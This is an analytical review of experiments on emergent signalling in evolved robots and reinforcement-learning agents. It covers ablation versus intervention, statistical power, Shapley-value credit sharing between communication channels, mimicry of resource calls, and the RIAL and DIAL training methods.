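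At top speed, a robot moves less than a centimetre between decisions. If the simulator measures distance in metres, driving straight towards the food earns at most about 1,400 points per decision, a small fraction of the bonus for approaching a signalling partner.

A fixed rule also overrode the network of any robot at the food 90% of the time and made the robot signal, leaving the network in control for the other 10%. A network that never chose to signal would still average 425 points per decision while waiting, compared with 750 for one that always did. Frequent signalling at the food is therefore not evidence that signalling evolved. By the historical definition, the emission is not a signal, because a programmer put it there.

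The response to the signal could still have evolved, but Montes-Gonzalez encouraged that too, by raising the bonus for approaching a partner from 500 points to 20,000. Montes-Gonzalez also tripled the strength of the signal input after finding that it barely affected the networks' choices.

The signal gave the robots little information that they didn't already have. Only a partner at the food could send it, and the receiver's input encoded that partner's direction, weakened by distance. This was nearly the direction of the food, which the receiver already had, so the main new information was that the partner had arrived. The input also fell to zero when the partner was straight ahead, so a robot driving directly at its partner received the same input as when there was no signal.

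### Success with the signal on and off

Montes-Gonzalez tested the final controllers in 500 episodes of 25 seconds with the signal on and 500 with it off. A reached the food in 49.8% of episodes with the signal and 49.0% without it. B reached it in 71.2% with the signal and 73.4% without. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

This comparison is *interventional*, meaning the experimenter decides whether the signal is present, so a difference larger than chance must be due to the signal. It measures the robots' dependence on the signal, which was small or absent. Measuring the signal's contribution would also require robots evolved without the channel, and Montes-Gonzalez evolved none.

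How small the dependence is depends on the number of episodes. If a robot's true success rate is *p* in both conditions, and each condition has *n* independent episodes, chance alone will keep the measured difference within this margin 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 500 episodes, the margin of error on the difference between signal on and signal off is 6.2 percentage points for A and 5.6 for B. The results are therefore compatible with a signal that raises A's success by up to seven points or lowers it by up to five. In another sample of 300 episodes, with the same controllers and time limit, A's success rate was 52.7%, so two measurements of the same condition differed by more than the on and off conditions did.

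Even a real effect of six points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. If a robot succeeds half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect requires about 1,600 episodes per condition, and the same chance of detecting a two-point effect requires about 9,800.

The signal's timing makes its effect even harder to detect. B can hear a signal only if A has already reached the food, which happens in at most about half the episodes. A signal that raised B's success by ten points in those episodes would raise it by at most about five points overall.

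The test could also miss a small saving of time. When the time allowed increased from 8 to 25 seconds, A's success rate rose from 15.7% to 52.7% and B's from 21.0% to 72.7%. At that pace, giving A almost three more seconds raises its success rate by about six percentage points. A signal that saved A two seconds on average would probably not show up in 500 episodes.

Using the same starting positions and random numbers in both conditions would make the test more sensitive without more computing. Each pair of episodes would run identically until the first robot reached the food, and any later difference would come from the signal.

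### Stuck robots that hear a signal

A second measure appears to contradict the first. Montes-Gonzalez compared all the decisions a stuck robot made when it heard a signal with all those it made when it did not, using 150 episodes at each of four time limits.

| Time limit | Freed, signal heard | Freed, no signal | Stuck decisions with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 s | 11.1% | 3.5% | 36 |
| 12.5 s | 11.2% | 2.3% | 269 |
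| 16.7 s | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1,020 |
| 25 s | 12.2% | 1.5% | 2,054 |

In the longest episodes, stuck robots got free about eight times as often when they heard a signal. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that the signal helps stuck robots locally more than it guides robots to the food, and describes this use as emergent because neither social bonus includes a term for being stuck. But a stuck robot can earn the bonus for approaching its partner only by moving again, so the fitness function rewarded something close to this use.

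A robot pressed against a wall gets nearly the same sensor readings at every step, so its network may keep producing the same useless action. A new input could change that action, so a random input might free the robot just as well as the partner's signal.

The comparison is *observational*, however. Nobody assigned the signal to some stuck robots and withheld it from others. A robot hears it only after its partner has reached the food, and those moments differ from silent ones in several ways:

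- Two robots jammed against each other on the way to the food contribute only silent decisions, since neither can arrive.
- A partner tends to arrive when the obstacles leave an easy route, which may also make it easier for the other robot to get free.
- B reaches the food more often than A, so A hears the signal more often. The decisions with a signal therefore contain a larger share of A's jams.
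- Another fixed rule makes a stuck robot drive forward at random moments, with a probability that rises from 20% to 95% as the jam goes on. If jams differ in length between the two sets, so does the help from this rule.

A made-up example shows how much such differences could matter. Suppose that the signal has no effect, and that robots get free at 20% of decisions in easy jams and 1% in hard ones. If 59% of the decisions with a signal came from easy jams, against 3% of the silent ones, the rates would be 12.2% and 1.6%, almost exactly what Montes-Gonzalez found. This imbalance is large, but hard jams last much longer than easy ones, so a few of them can supply most of the silent decisions. The table somewhat supports this explanation. As episodes get longer, the rate without a signal falls from 3.5% to 1.5%, as it would if robots that never got free kept adding silent decisions, while the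 rate with a signal hardly changes.

Chance is a less likely explanation. The significance test treats 2,054 decisions as independent, although they come from 150 episodes and a robot stuck for three seconds makes about 50 of them. The test therefore overstates the evidence, but the difference would still be significant if the true uncertainty were three times as large.

### Whether both results can hold

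The signal could free stuck robots without helping them reach the food. A robot counted as free once it had moved in 24 of the last 30 physics steps, a tenth of a second of movement, so it could count as free and then run into the same obstacle again.

Still, the two results are hard to reconcile if the signal caused the whole difference. It would then have produced about 220 extra releases in 150 episodes, which should have raised the success rate noticeably unless most of them did not help the robots succeed. More likely, the signal helped stuck robots somewhat less than the rates suggest, or not at all.

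A better test would block the signal at random half the time when a robot was stuck and its partner was signalling. The cases with and without the signal would then differ, on average, only in the signal. The episodes with the signal off could serve the same purpose if the experimenter counted how often stuck robots got free after their partners had reached the food.

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) combined observation with intervention, using two agents trained by reinforcement learning on a small grid. The second agent moved right 38% of the time after message 0 and 29% after message 1, but this difference could have arisen only because both agents were reacting to the same scene. Replacing every message with 0 in the trained agents lowered the success rate, which had been 89.4%, so the messages had been helping.

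*Evolution, Self-organization and Swarm Robotics* (Trianni, Nolfi and Dorigo) describes an experiment that adds a signal instead of removing one. Three robots had to move towards and away from a lamp in step with one another, and in 11 of 20 runs they evolved to do this with the help of a tone. The researchers then played an artificial tone to a single robot. With one evolved controller, the robot stopped moving back and forth and held its distance from the lamp, then resumed when the tone ended. Because the researchers chose when the tone sounded, it must have caused the change. The same controller also kept three physical robots in step.

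### From simulation to physical robots

*Self-Organisation and Communication in Groups of Simulated and Physical Robots* (Trianni and Dorigo, 2006) also gives the details of the hole-avoidance experiment. The robots, each about 12 centimetres wide, gripped one another to form a single body, and each could feel the others pulling and pushing.

The robots without direct communication coordinated through these forces alone. The hand-designed signal was a reflex that sounded a tone whenever a robot sensed a hole, so only the response to it could evolve. The fitness function rewarded fast, straight movement and penalised pulling against one another, sensing holes and falling. It did not reward making a sound.

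Each version had ten evolutionary runs, and the researchers retested the best controller from each run in 100 trials. Both the evolved tone and the reflex did significantly better than no tone. The robots with no tone were a no-channel control for sound, so both kinds of tone made a positive contribution. The reflex forced the robots to signal by rule, as Montes-Gonzalez's robots did at the food, but the control shows that they gained from responding to the tone.

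The evolved tone was more selective than the reflex. Robots generally sounded it at a hole unless they already felt a strong pull or a tone had already sounded. In both cases the group had begun to move away, and another tone could have disrupted its coordination.

The researchers then tested one controller from each version in 30 trials on physical robots. Average performance was at most 20% lower than in simulation, mainly because the real robots took longer to agree on a direction. Montes-Gonzalez's networks did much worse when moved to a new simulator without further evolution, but they had evolved without any physics, whereas the gripping robots had evolved in a simulator that already included the forces between them.

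Small samples limit the physical tests too. Swarm-bots' *Hole avoidance*, a web page from the project that built the robots, reports that three connected robots, running earlier controllers with the reflex tone, completed 20 trials in an arena with open edges and never fell. That result is still compatible with a true fall rate of up to 14%.

The evolved tone may also contribute less in physical robots than in simulation, though one controller per version is too few to establish this. The real robots' tracks gripped well enough that a robot hanging almost entirely over an edge could still pull on the others. This helped the robots that coordinated only through physical forces and those with the reflex tone, but gave no clear advantage to those with the evolved tone.

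## Agents that hear themselves: removing two channels separately and together

An agent's call can usually reach its own hearing input as well as its partner's. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, gave evolving agents both channels, then removed each alone and both together. The results show that the loss from removing one channel can be a poor measure of how much that channel matters.

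Marocco and Nolfi's robots could already hear themselves, although Nunley describes self-hearing as absent from earlier minimal models of evolved communication. Each robot received its own signal from the previous time step through a separate input. When Marocco and Nolfi silenced the evolved teams, they blocked only the signals of other robots, so they did not measure what a robot gained from hearing itself.

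### The predator and the warning

Nunley modelled the task on vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for different predators, hiding in bushes from eagles and climbing trees to avoid leopards. Two agents move about a square area, and an agent that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. The area has 16 cells, each randomly assigned one of two types of cover. Every 150 time steps a predator attacks and eliminates any agent in the wrong type of cover. A trial contains five attacks.

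Only one agent, the randomly chosen sentinel, receives a warning that shows which cover will be safe. Its partner can sense neither the predator nor the sentinel's position, so it has to rely on the sentinel's call.

Both agents run the same neural network of five neurons, which all feed into one another. Their activity changes gradually, which gives the network a short memory. The network has two inputs for the cover under the agent, two for the warning and one for sound. Its outputs control the agent's movement and a call that is either on or off. Evolution sets all 83 of its parameters.

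The sound input adds the partner's call to the agent's own call from one time step earlier. It is 0 when neither agent calls, 1 when one of them does and 2 when both do. An agent whose input is 1 cannot tell from that number alone whether it is hearing its partner or itself.

Fitness depended mostly on a pair's worst trial:

fitness = 0.9 × (lowest survival in 20 trials) + 0.1 × (average survival)

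A pair with full survival in 19 of 20 trials and half survival in the other would average 0.975, but its fitness would be only about 0.55. Nunley carried out more than 2,000 evolutionary runs, each with a population of 30 over 150 generations. About 5% of the runs produced an agent with a perfect fitness of 1.0, and Nunley analysed these 112 agents.

### Three ways of calling

To find out when each agent called, Nunley held its inputs fixed for 100 time steps and recorded how much it called and moved. The inputs represented three situations: a warned agent on safe cover, a warned agent on unsafe cover, and an agent with no warning. Nunley took each measurement with self-hearing on and off. An agent counted as dependent on self-hearing if switching it off changed its total calling by more than 1.0, or if the agent then moved about as much on safe cover as on unsafe cover (a difference below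 1.0). Three strategies accounted for 91 of the 112 agents:

- Safety callers (44 agents) called once they were on safe cover and did not depend on hearing themselves.
- Alarm indicators (25 agents) called whenever there was a predator, wherever they stood, and did not depend on hearing themselves either.
- Self-regulatory callers (22 agents) also called throughout the threat, but depended on hearing their own call.

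Of the other 21 agents, five called from safety and depended on self-hearing, four called only when in danger, and 12 called steadily regardless of the situation.

Dependence on self-hearing was much more common among agents that called during the threat (47%) than among those that called from safety (10%). Nunley attributes this difference to timing. An agent that calls from safety has already escaped, so its call cannot help it escape. An agent that calls while still moving can come to use its own call to control the movement.

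These labels describe when the agents call, but they don't account for how the partner learns where to go. If the call sounded the same at every threat, the partner would know that a predator was coming but not which cover was safe. A call from safe cover wouldn't be enough either, because the partner cannot see which type of cover the caller is on. Since the pairs survived every attack, the calls must have differed between the two warnings in some way, such as their presence or timing.

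Nunley's measurements would probably miss such a difference because they are averages over the two types of cover. Suppose an agent calls whenever the warning shows that type A is safe and stays silent when type B is. It would call in half of the safe situations and half of the unsafe ones, and so look like an alarm indicator, although its call would identify the safe cover.

### Removing one call, the other, and both

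Nunley then returned the agents to the two-agent task and switched off self-hearing, the partner's call, or both. The scores are averages over 20 random trials per agent.

| What the agents could hear | Safety callers | Alarm indicators | Self-regulatory callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partner's call only (self-hearing removed) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Own call only (partner's call removed) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
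| Neither | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Removing the partner's call reduced all three groups to the same score. Removing self-hearing barely lowered the safety callers' score but cut the self-regulatory callers' score by more than half.

This order is partly built into the comparison, because Nunley had sorted the agents by whether they depended on self-hearing. For example, the safety callers exclude the five agents that called from safety but depended on self-hearing. The test still adds information, because the sorting used single agents with fixed inputs, while the scores come from pairs in the full task. It also shows that the sorting missed some dependence, since alarm indicators had counted as independent of self-hearing but lost 0.27 without it. Nunley concludes that dependence is a matter of degree.

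Self-regulatory callers' scores fell by 0.60 without self-hearing, by 0.42 without the partner's call, and by 0.77 without either. The two separate losses add up to 1.02, which is more than the loss from removing both channels and more than the callers' entire score.

The discrepancy arises because the value of one call depends on whether the agents can hear the other call. If self-regulatory callers can hear themselves, adding the partner's call raises their score from 0.58 to 1.00, a gain of 0.42. If they cannot, it raises their score from 0.23 to 0.40, a gain of 0.17. Each figure is correct for the condition in which it was measured.

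Removing channels one at a time can also make them look worthless. Suppose two channels carry the same warning, and a team scores 1.0 with either or both of them and 0.5 with neither. Silencing either channel alone doesn't change the score, but silencing both halves it.

Two components can also each seem necessary when together they contribute nothing. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the example of two neurons that help a network only if both are present or both are absent, and harm it if only one is present. If the network scores 0.5 with both or neither and 0.3 with only one, removing either neuron alone lowers the score by 0.2, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

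### Sharing the credit between channels

One solution is to fix the order. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Memory Is Communication*, where they measure separately how much an agent gains from its own memory and from a partner's message. They propose always adding memory first, so that results from different tasks are comparable. However, a different order would give each source a different share of the credit.

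The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, averages over every order instead. Start with all channels off and switch them on one by one, noting how much each raises the score. A channel's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. With two channels there are only two orders, so the value of the partner's call is

½ × [(score with partner's call only − score with neither) + (score with both − score with own call only)]

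The value of the agent's own call has the same form, with the two calls exchanged. The gains in each group are as follows.

| Agents | Call | Gain if added first | Gain if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | Partner's | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 1.00 − 0.58 = 0.42 | 0.385 |
| Safety callers | Own | 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03 | 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 | 0.065 |
| Alarm indicators | Partner's | 0.73 − 0.39 = 0.34 | 1.00 − 0.58 = 0.42 | 0.380 |
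| Alarm indicators | Own | 0.58 − 0.39 = 0.19 | 1.00 − 0.73 = 0.27 | 0.230 |
| Self-regulatory callers | Partner's | 0.40 − 0.23 = 0.17 | 1.00 − 0.58 = 0.42 | 0.295 |
| Self-regulatory callers | Own | 0.58 − 0.23 = 0.35 | 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60 | 0.475 |

In each group, the two values add up to the loss from removing both calls. For safety callers, 0.385 + 0.065 = 0.45, which is 1.00 − 0.55. For self-regulatory callers, 0.295 + 0.475 = 0.77, which is 1.00 − 0.23. This always holds, because the gains from adding the channels in any order add up to the difference between the score with all channels and the score with none, and averaging over orders doesn't change that total.

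The partner's call therefore accounts for about 86% of the joint loss in safety callers, while the caller's own call accounts for about 62% in self-regulatory callers. Removing only the partner's call does not show this difference, because the loss is 0.42 in both groups.

Hearing one call increased the gain from adding the other, by 0.07 for safety callers, 0.08 for alarm indicators and 0.25 for self-regulatory callers. The Shapley value divides this increase equally between the two calls. For self-regulatory callers, the partner's call therefore gets 0.295, which is its gain of 0.17 when added first plus half of 0.25.

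The equal split follows from a fairness rule, not from a measurement. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists four conditions for dividing a total into shares, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The shares add up to the total, a channel that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing, and two channels that add the same to every combination get the same share. The fourth condition is linearity: if a score is the sum of two others, each channel's share of it is the sum of its shares in those two. Because of linearity, the Shapley values calculated from Nunley's group averages equal the averages of the agents' individual Shapley values, apart from rounding errors of less than 0.01.

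For some purposes, a single loss is the better measure. An engineer who wants to know the effect of self-hearing failing in a team of self-regulatory callers needs the drop of 0.60, since the other channel would still be working. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit for a result the channels produced together.

Two channels have four combinations to test, but the number doubles with each added channel, so ten would have 1,024. Researchers have also used the method on parts much smaller than channels. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* applies it to parts of the networks that control evolved agents, and *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to trace how individual units in deep networks affect outputs with thousands of pixels or words. The method can also divide credit among single messages.

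### Calling in order to act

Nunley concludes that safety callers act and then communicate, while self-regulatory callers communicate in order to act. The drop from 1.00 to 0.40 without self-hearing does not establish this, because it could have arisen in two ways. An agent that can no longer hear its own call might lose control of its escape. Or it might stop calling, because hearing its call had kept it calling, and so leave its partner without guidance. Nunley's criterion for dependence covers both cases, since a large change in calling was enough to classify an agent as dependent.

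The scores without the partner's call separate the two explanations, because neither agent can hear the other and so calling more or less cannot affect the partner. Self-regulatory callers scored 0.58 with self-hearing and 0.23 without it, and the difference of 0.35 must come from the effect of an agent's call on its own behaviour. The corresponding difference was 0.19 for alarm indicators and 0.03 for safety callers. This comparison is better evidence for Nunley's conclusion than the drop to 0.40.

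It is unclear what the call does inside the network. Self-regulatory pairs call almost continuously during a threat, so each agent's sound input is usually 2. Removing either call leaves an input of 1, and removing both leaves 0. The call could help the agent by carrying information about the threat, or the agent's network could have come to rely on a steady input, as the beacon team in Montes-Gonzalez's experiment probably did.

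Replacing the agent's own call with a constant tone would help distinguish between these explanations. If the agents escaped equally well with the tone, they needed the input but not any information in it. If they did worse, the changes in their own calling mattered.

A call that affects only the caller is not a signal by the historical definition. The self-regulatory call counts as a signal because the partner needs it too, but it also has a second function that involves no receiver. Nunley suggests that this may help explain why some animals give alarm calls even when few others are there to hear them.

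If this idea is right, noise that drowns out calls should harm animals that call while fleeing more than animals that call from safety, such as meerkat sentinels, which move to a lookout first. Noise would usually mask other animals' calls as well as the caller's own, so the closest comparison is with the agents that could hear neither. Among those agents, too, self-regulatory callers did much worse than safety callers (0.23 against 0.55).

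### A call as memory

Nunley also raises the possibility that five neurons have too little memory and that the agents use their own calls to make up for it. If an agent starts calling when it receives a warning and keeps calling because it hears itself, it has stored the warning outside its network.

Mirolli and Parisi, in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, had already evolved agents that used a signal in this way. An agent stood at one end of a corridor with a mushroom at the other, and it could see whether the mushroom was edible or poisonous only from the cell next to the mushroom. Each step used energy. Another agent, chosen at random from the population, stood beside the mushroom and emitted a signal. In one version the speaker signalled once and left. The listener needed ten steps to reach the mushroom, and its network had no internal memory, so it could remember the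 information only by repeating the signal and hearing itself.

Fitness in this version fluctuated between 0.78 and 0.95, where 1 was the maximum and 0.55 the best an agent could do without signals. It fluctuated between 0.5 and 0.8 in the version where the speaker kept signalling and the listener did not hear itself. The self-hearing agents did better although they heard the speaker only once.

Mirolli and Parisi explain this by the speaker's interests. Informing others brought the speaker no benefit, as among Floreano and colleagues' unrelated robots, and good signals collapsed whenever they evolved. An agent that also had to remember things by talking to itself benefited from using clear signals. Nunley's pairs were clones with no conflict of interest, so hearing themselves must have helped in some other way, plausibly as memory.

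The simpler of the two controllers in Marocco and Nolfi's experiment had no internal neurons, so the copy of its own last signal was its only record of the past. The other controller had two internal neurons that could store information, and it did better only when the robots could hear one another. The robots apparently needed memory mainly to use their team-mates' signals.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, developed a test for outside memory. They trained agents of different sizes to find a goal on a grid, with or without a visible path. If a smaller agent with the path does at least as well as a larger agent without it, they conclude that the path has replaced some internal memory. For example, an agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The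 shortest path also leads to the goal, so some of the benefit may come from guidance rather than memory.

The same design would suit Nunley's agents. An experimenter could evolve controllers of five, ten and twenty neurons, each with and without self-hearing. If ten neurons without self-hearing did as well as five with it, self-hearing would probably be a substitute for memory. If self-hearing still helped the largest controllers, it would have to serve some other function.

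But more predictable events do not always reduce the need for messages. In preliminary tests by Talebirad and colleagues, pairs of language models invented a code for shapes while keeping notes and a record of recent rounds. As the probability that a shape repeated rose from 0 to 0.95, the average length of the shortest working code fell from 2.67 symbols to one. When the shapes instead followed a hidden cycle, which a model with a good memory could have learned, the messages did not get shorter. Memory may therefore replace a message only if the agent can use what it has stored.

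### Training agents without the self-hearing channel

Nunley evolved every population with self-hearing, so the ablations measure dependence, not contribution. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, ran the missing type of control on agents trained by reinforcement learning. They asked whether agents that start without language would come to monitor their own messages.

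Each agent in a pair had one of three private states, which it saw only at the first of ten time steps. Each had to act on both its own state and its partner's, so the agents had to inform each other. They could send one of six symbols or stay silent, and speaking carried a small penalty. Each agent also received an echo of its own last message, but in a quarter of cases the echo was a random symbol instead.

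Ten pairs of agents trained with the echo and ten without it. Messages raised the agents' average accuracy by 0.288 with the echo and 0.283 without, so hearing themselves contributed almost nothing to their ability to communicate. Each agent had 128 memory units and retained its own state perfectly whether or not it had trained with the echo. This fits the idea that larger networks have less need to use their own calls as memory, though the task and training method also differ from Nunley's.

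Agents trained with the echo nevertheless used it. After a corrupted echo, they were 12 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. When Wu and Xiao silenced the echo in the trained agents, this response disappeared. In a test that forced a mismatch, the next message raised the partner's accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points compared with silence. The agents thus relied on the echo to correct errors, although it added little to their overall success.

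Another control addressed the problem of a familiar input by training ten more pairs with an echo that carried the agent's own message from the same time step of a different episode. The echo had the same mix of symbols and silences as a real one but was unrelated to what the agent had just sent. These pairs communicated about as well as the others and did not respond to mismatches. A comparable test of Nunley's agents would play each agent a recording of its own calls from another attack, and any drop in performance would show that the agent needed its current call.

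### What the perfect scorers leave out

Nunley's choice of agents also limits the conclusions. The 39% of safety callers and 20% of self-regulatory callers are shares of the 112 perfect scorers. The other 95% of runs produced agents with high but imperfect survival, which may have used the strategies in different proportions. If one strategy reaches a perfect score more easily, it will be over-represented among the 112.

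Estimating a pair's score without calls shows how far dependence and contribution might differ. The sentinel could always reach safe cover, and its partner would guess correctly half the time. If each attack counted separately, the pair would score about 0.75, and the calls would contribute 0.25 in all three groups. The joint losses, which range from 0.45 to 0.77, would then overstate the contribution by a factor of about two to three. If an eliminated agent missed the rest of the trial, the score without calls would be lower and the contribution larger. Nunley does not report which rule applied.

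Evolving four new populations, one with both calls, one with only the partner's call, one with only self-hearing and one with neither, would remove the uncertainty. The same Shapley calculation on their four scores would then measure what each channel contributed. The experiment would also show whether agents that evolve without self-hearing can reach a perfect score another way, as the safety callers' small loss without it suggests they could.

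## One gridworld, two ways of finding a signal: evolution and reinforcement learning

Nunley's evolved agents and Wu and Xiao's trained agents did different tasks, so comparing them does not show how the method affects the search for a signal. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) used both methods on the same kind of gridworld, a board of tiles on which agents move one tile at a time. They studied whether communication starts more easily when agents can imitate a useful signal that already exists.

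### Resources that call

Two agents collect a resource by standing on its tile at the same time, and a new resource then appears at a random place. An episode lasts 50 time steps. The pair earns 10 points for each resource and loses 0.1 for each step in which it collects none. An agent can tell when it is on a resource, but its partner has to get there too, so neither agent gains by keeping the location to itself.

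In each time step, an agent moves, stands still or emits one of several signals, so it gives up a move whenever it signals. The resources also emit signals from time to time. With its four sensors, an agent can detect roughly which direction a signal came from, but not how far away the source is or whether it was a resource or the partner.

The resources' calls are cues, and Cope and McBurney varied whether the agents could emit the same calls. Biologists mostly study mimicry as deception, as when harmless moths deter bats by imitating the sounds of toxic ones. In the gridworld, an agent that stands on a resource and copies its call draws its partner there, and both gain.

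### Why an existing call helps

Cope and McBurney explain the benefit with a simplified model. Suppose that a resource is in one of four places with equal probability, and a listener earns 1 for going to the right one. An untrained speaker sends random messages, so the listener scores 0.25 whatever it does with them. Now let an outside source that always names the right place send a fraction *q* of the messages. A listener that follows every message scores

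*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.25

With *q* = 0.2, the score is 0.4, so the listener does better by following messages even though four out of five are still noise. Once it follows them, a speaker that copies the source's code raises the score on its own messages from 0.25 to 1.

A stronger source does not always help more. At the start, the listener gains 0.75 × *q* from following messages, which increases with the source's share. But the speaker can affect the score only when the source is not speaking, so it gains only 0.75 × (1 − *q*) from learning the code, which decreases with the source's share. Cope and McBurney suggest that the source may help most if it fades during training, but they did not test this.

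The model also covers a speaker that has something else to do. Let it earn *u* for the team by working instead of signalling. If it always works and the listener guesses among *n* places, the team earns α = *u* + 1/*n*. In general, the team's score is

α × P(speaker works) + accuracy × P(speaker signals)

where accuracy is how often the listener is right after a signal. With *u* = 0.4 and four places, α is 0.65. Perfect communication would earn 1, but a pair whose signals lead the listener to the right place half the time does worse than a pair that never signals, and selection removes it. Accuracy has to jump from 0.25 to more than 0.65 in one step. A population that signals all the time to no effect earns only 0.25, so any improvement in accuracy can spread there. Agents that have learned to do well in silence are thus in a worse position to start communicating than agents that do badly.

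The jump is more likely if the listener already responds to signals. Suppose mutations large enough to change what an agent does occur with probability 0.01, and the speaker has five actions and the listener four. If the listener already has a different response to each signal, a single mutation in the speaker can be enough, and its probability is 0.01/5, or 1 in 500. If the listener ignores signals, both agents have to mutate in matching ways at once, and the probability of that is at most 0.01² / (5 × 4), or 1 in 200,000.

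### Twenty evolved runs and thirty trained ones

For the evolutionary runs, Cope and McBurney used a five-by-five board, a population of 256 networks and a single resource call. They ran evolution ten times with a call that agents could copy and ten times with one they could not. Seven of the ten runs failed in each condition. They report that mimicry had a significant effect on the emergence of communication, but their reward curves include only the three successful runs from each condition.

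This is weak evidence that mimicry helps communication start to evolve, because such a benefit should have led to fewer failures. The benefit could still exist, since three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%.

The reinforcement-learning runs used MAPPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the team will do. Actions that lead to better results than the critic predicted become more probable. The small board was much too easy for MAPPO, so Cope and McBurney enlarged it to ten by ten tiles and gave the resources five calls. They ran ten seeds for each of three degrees of overlap, and all 30 runs succeeded.

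| Resource calls the agents could copy | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Resources per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.51 | 0.91 | 1.34 |
| One | 11.90 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 | 1.47 |

The last column follows from the scoring, since a pair that collects *k* resources earns 10.1*k* − 5. The standard deviations must describe differences between runs, because the scores of single episodes come in steps of 10.1 and would have a standard deviation far above 0.91.

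Agents that could copy every call improved earliest. Those that could copy one call began to improve at the same time as those that could copy none, but then improved much faster than either other group. By the end, agents that could copy one call did clearly better than those that could copy all of them. The mean for agents that could copy none is too uncertain to rank. The standard deviation over ten runs was 7.92, which gives a standard error of 2.5, more than the gap between this mean and either of the others. Mimicry's largest effect was on how much the outcome depended on chance.

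Agents that can copy every call have no signal of their own. When an agent hears a call from the left, it cannot tell whether a resource or its partner is there, and a partner that calls from an empty tile misleads it. The best runs without mimicry finished well above those with full mimicry, presumably because their agents could tell resources and partners apart.

Agents that could copy one resource call also had signals that no resource used. Cope and McBurney recorded how often these agents' signals were copies of the resource call. The share rose sharply at about the time performance began to improve quickly, and fell after performance levelled off. This fits the idea that the agents used the copied call to get started and then replaced it with less ambiguous signals, but the timing alone does not show that the replacement improved their scores.

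Reinforcement learning succeeded in every run on the harder board, while evolution failed in 14 of 20 runs on the easier one. The comparison has limits, however. The networks had four hidden layers of 128 units, with about 49,000 weights between those layers alone, whereas Floreano and colleagues' robots had 30. Networks of that size suit methods that compute which way to change each weight. The amount of experience also matters, since the five million steps behind the MAPPO results would cover only about 390 generations of 256 networks, even with one episode per network. The curves do not allow a direct comparison of speed either, because they are plotted against generations for evolution and time steps for MAPPO.

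The study measures how the chance to copy calls affected the agents, but not what the channel contributed, because every agent in both sets of runs could signal.

### How the listener's error reaches the speaker

MAPPO treats a signal as one more action and makes it more or less likely depending on the reward. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares this approach with one that corrects the speaker directly.

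In their first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent's network estimates the return from each action and each message. The agent usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. When the reward arrives, the algorithm compares it with the estimate for the message sent and adjusts the sender's weights to reduce the error. Beyond the reward, the sender gets no feedback on whether the listener understood.

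In the second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), a message is a real number during training and passes directly from the sender's network into the listener's. Training then takes these steps:

1. The sender's network produces a number, and the algorithm adds random noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
2. The listener's network takes this number as an input and estimates the return from each of its actions.
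3. The listener acts, and the algorithm compares its estimate with the reward.
4. The algorithm calculates how the listener's error would have changed if the message had been slightly higher or lower.
5. It passes this result back to the sender and adjusts the sender's weights so that the message moves in the direction that reduces the listener's error.

After training, the agents can send only 0 or 1, so the algorithm rounds each message. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential. It blurs intermediate values, which pushes the sender towards the two extremes, where rounding loses little information.

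A game with one bit of information shows why the correction matters at the start of learning. The sender sees 0 or 1, and the listener guesses which, with a reward of 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. An untrained RIAL listener guesses at random, so the average reward is 0 for every message and the sender has no reason to prefer one. Under DIAL, the listener's random initial weights might make its estimate for guessing 1 rise slightly with the message. If so, when the sender sees 1 and the listener guesses 1, the reward exceeds the estimate, and a higher message would have reduced the error. When the sender sees 0 and the listener guesses 1, the reward falls short of the estimate, and a lower message would have reduced the error. The sender therefore learns to send high numbers for 1 and low numbers for 0. Foerster and colleagues prove the same point for a slightly more complex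 game.

They tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a message only by switching a lamp on or off. The team wins if a prisoner correctly announces that everyone has visited the room. With three agents, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes and did far better than agents without a lamp. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a lamp. Agents that shared one network did better under both methods. Sharing a network resembles evolving a team of clones, because every agent speaks and listens with the same weights.

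The gap was widest in a task with pictures of handwritten digits. Each agent saw one digit and had to name its partner's after exchanging four one-bit messages. Four bits can distinguish 16 cases, which is enough for ten digits. DIAL agents learned a binary code, while RIAL agents failed at the task.

DIAL gets this advantage by relaxing the separation between the agents. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that a continuous message turns the two networks into a single large one, where each agent can access the other's internal states. In their view, restricting messages to discrete symbols is what makes a simulation genuinely multi-agent.

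### What evolution has in place of the correction

In evolution, each genome gets one score for its whole team of clones. A poor score could come from bad speaking, bad listening or bad movement, and the speaker gets no information about which way to change its message.

But evolution avoids the problem that RIAL has in the one-bit game, because it does not average over listeners. Each genome combines one way of speaking with one way of listening, so a matching pair scores 1 and a mismatched pair scores −1. If every genome fixes one message per state and one guess per message at random, 2 of the 16 possible combinations are signalling systems. A starting population of 256 would contain about 32 of them, and selection would only need to copy them.

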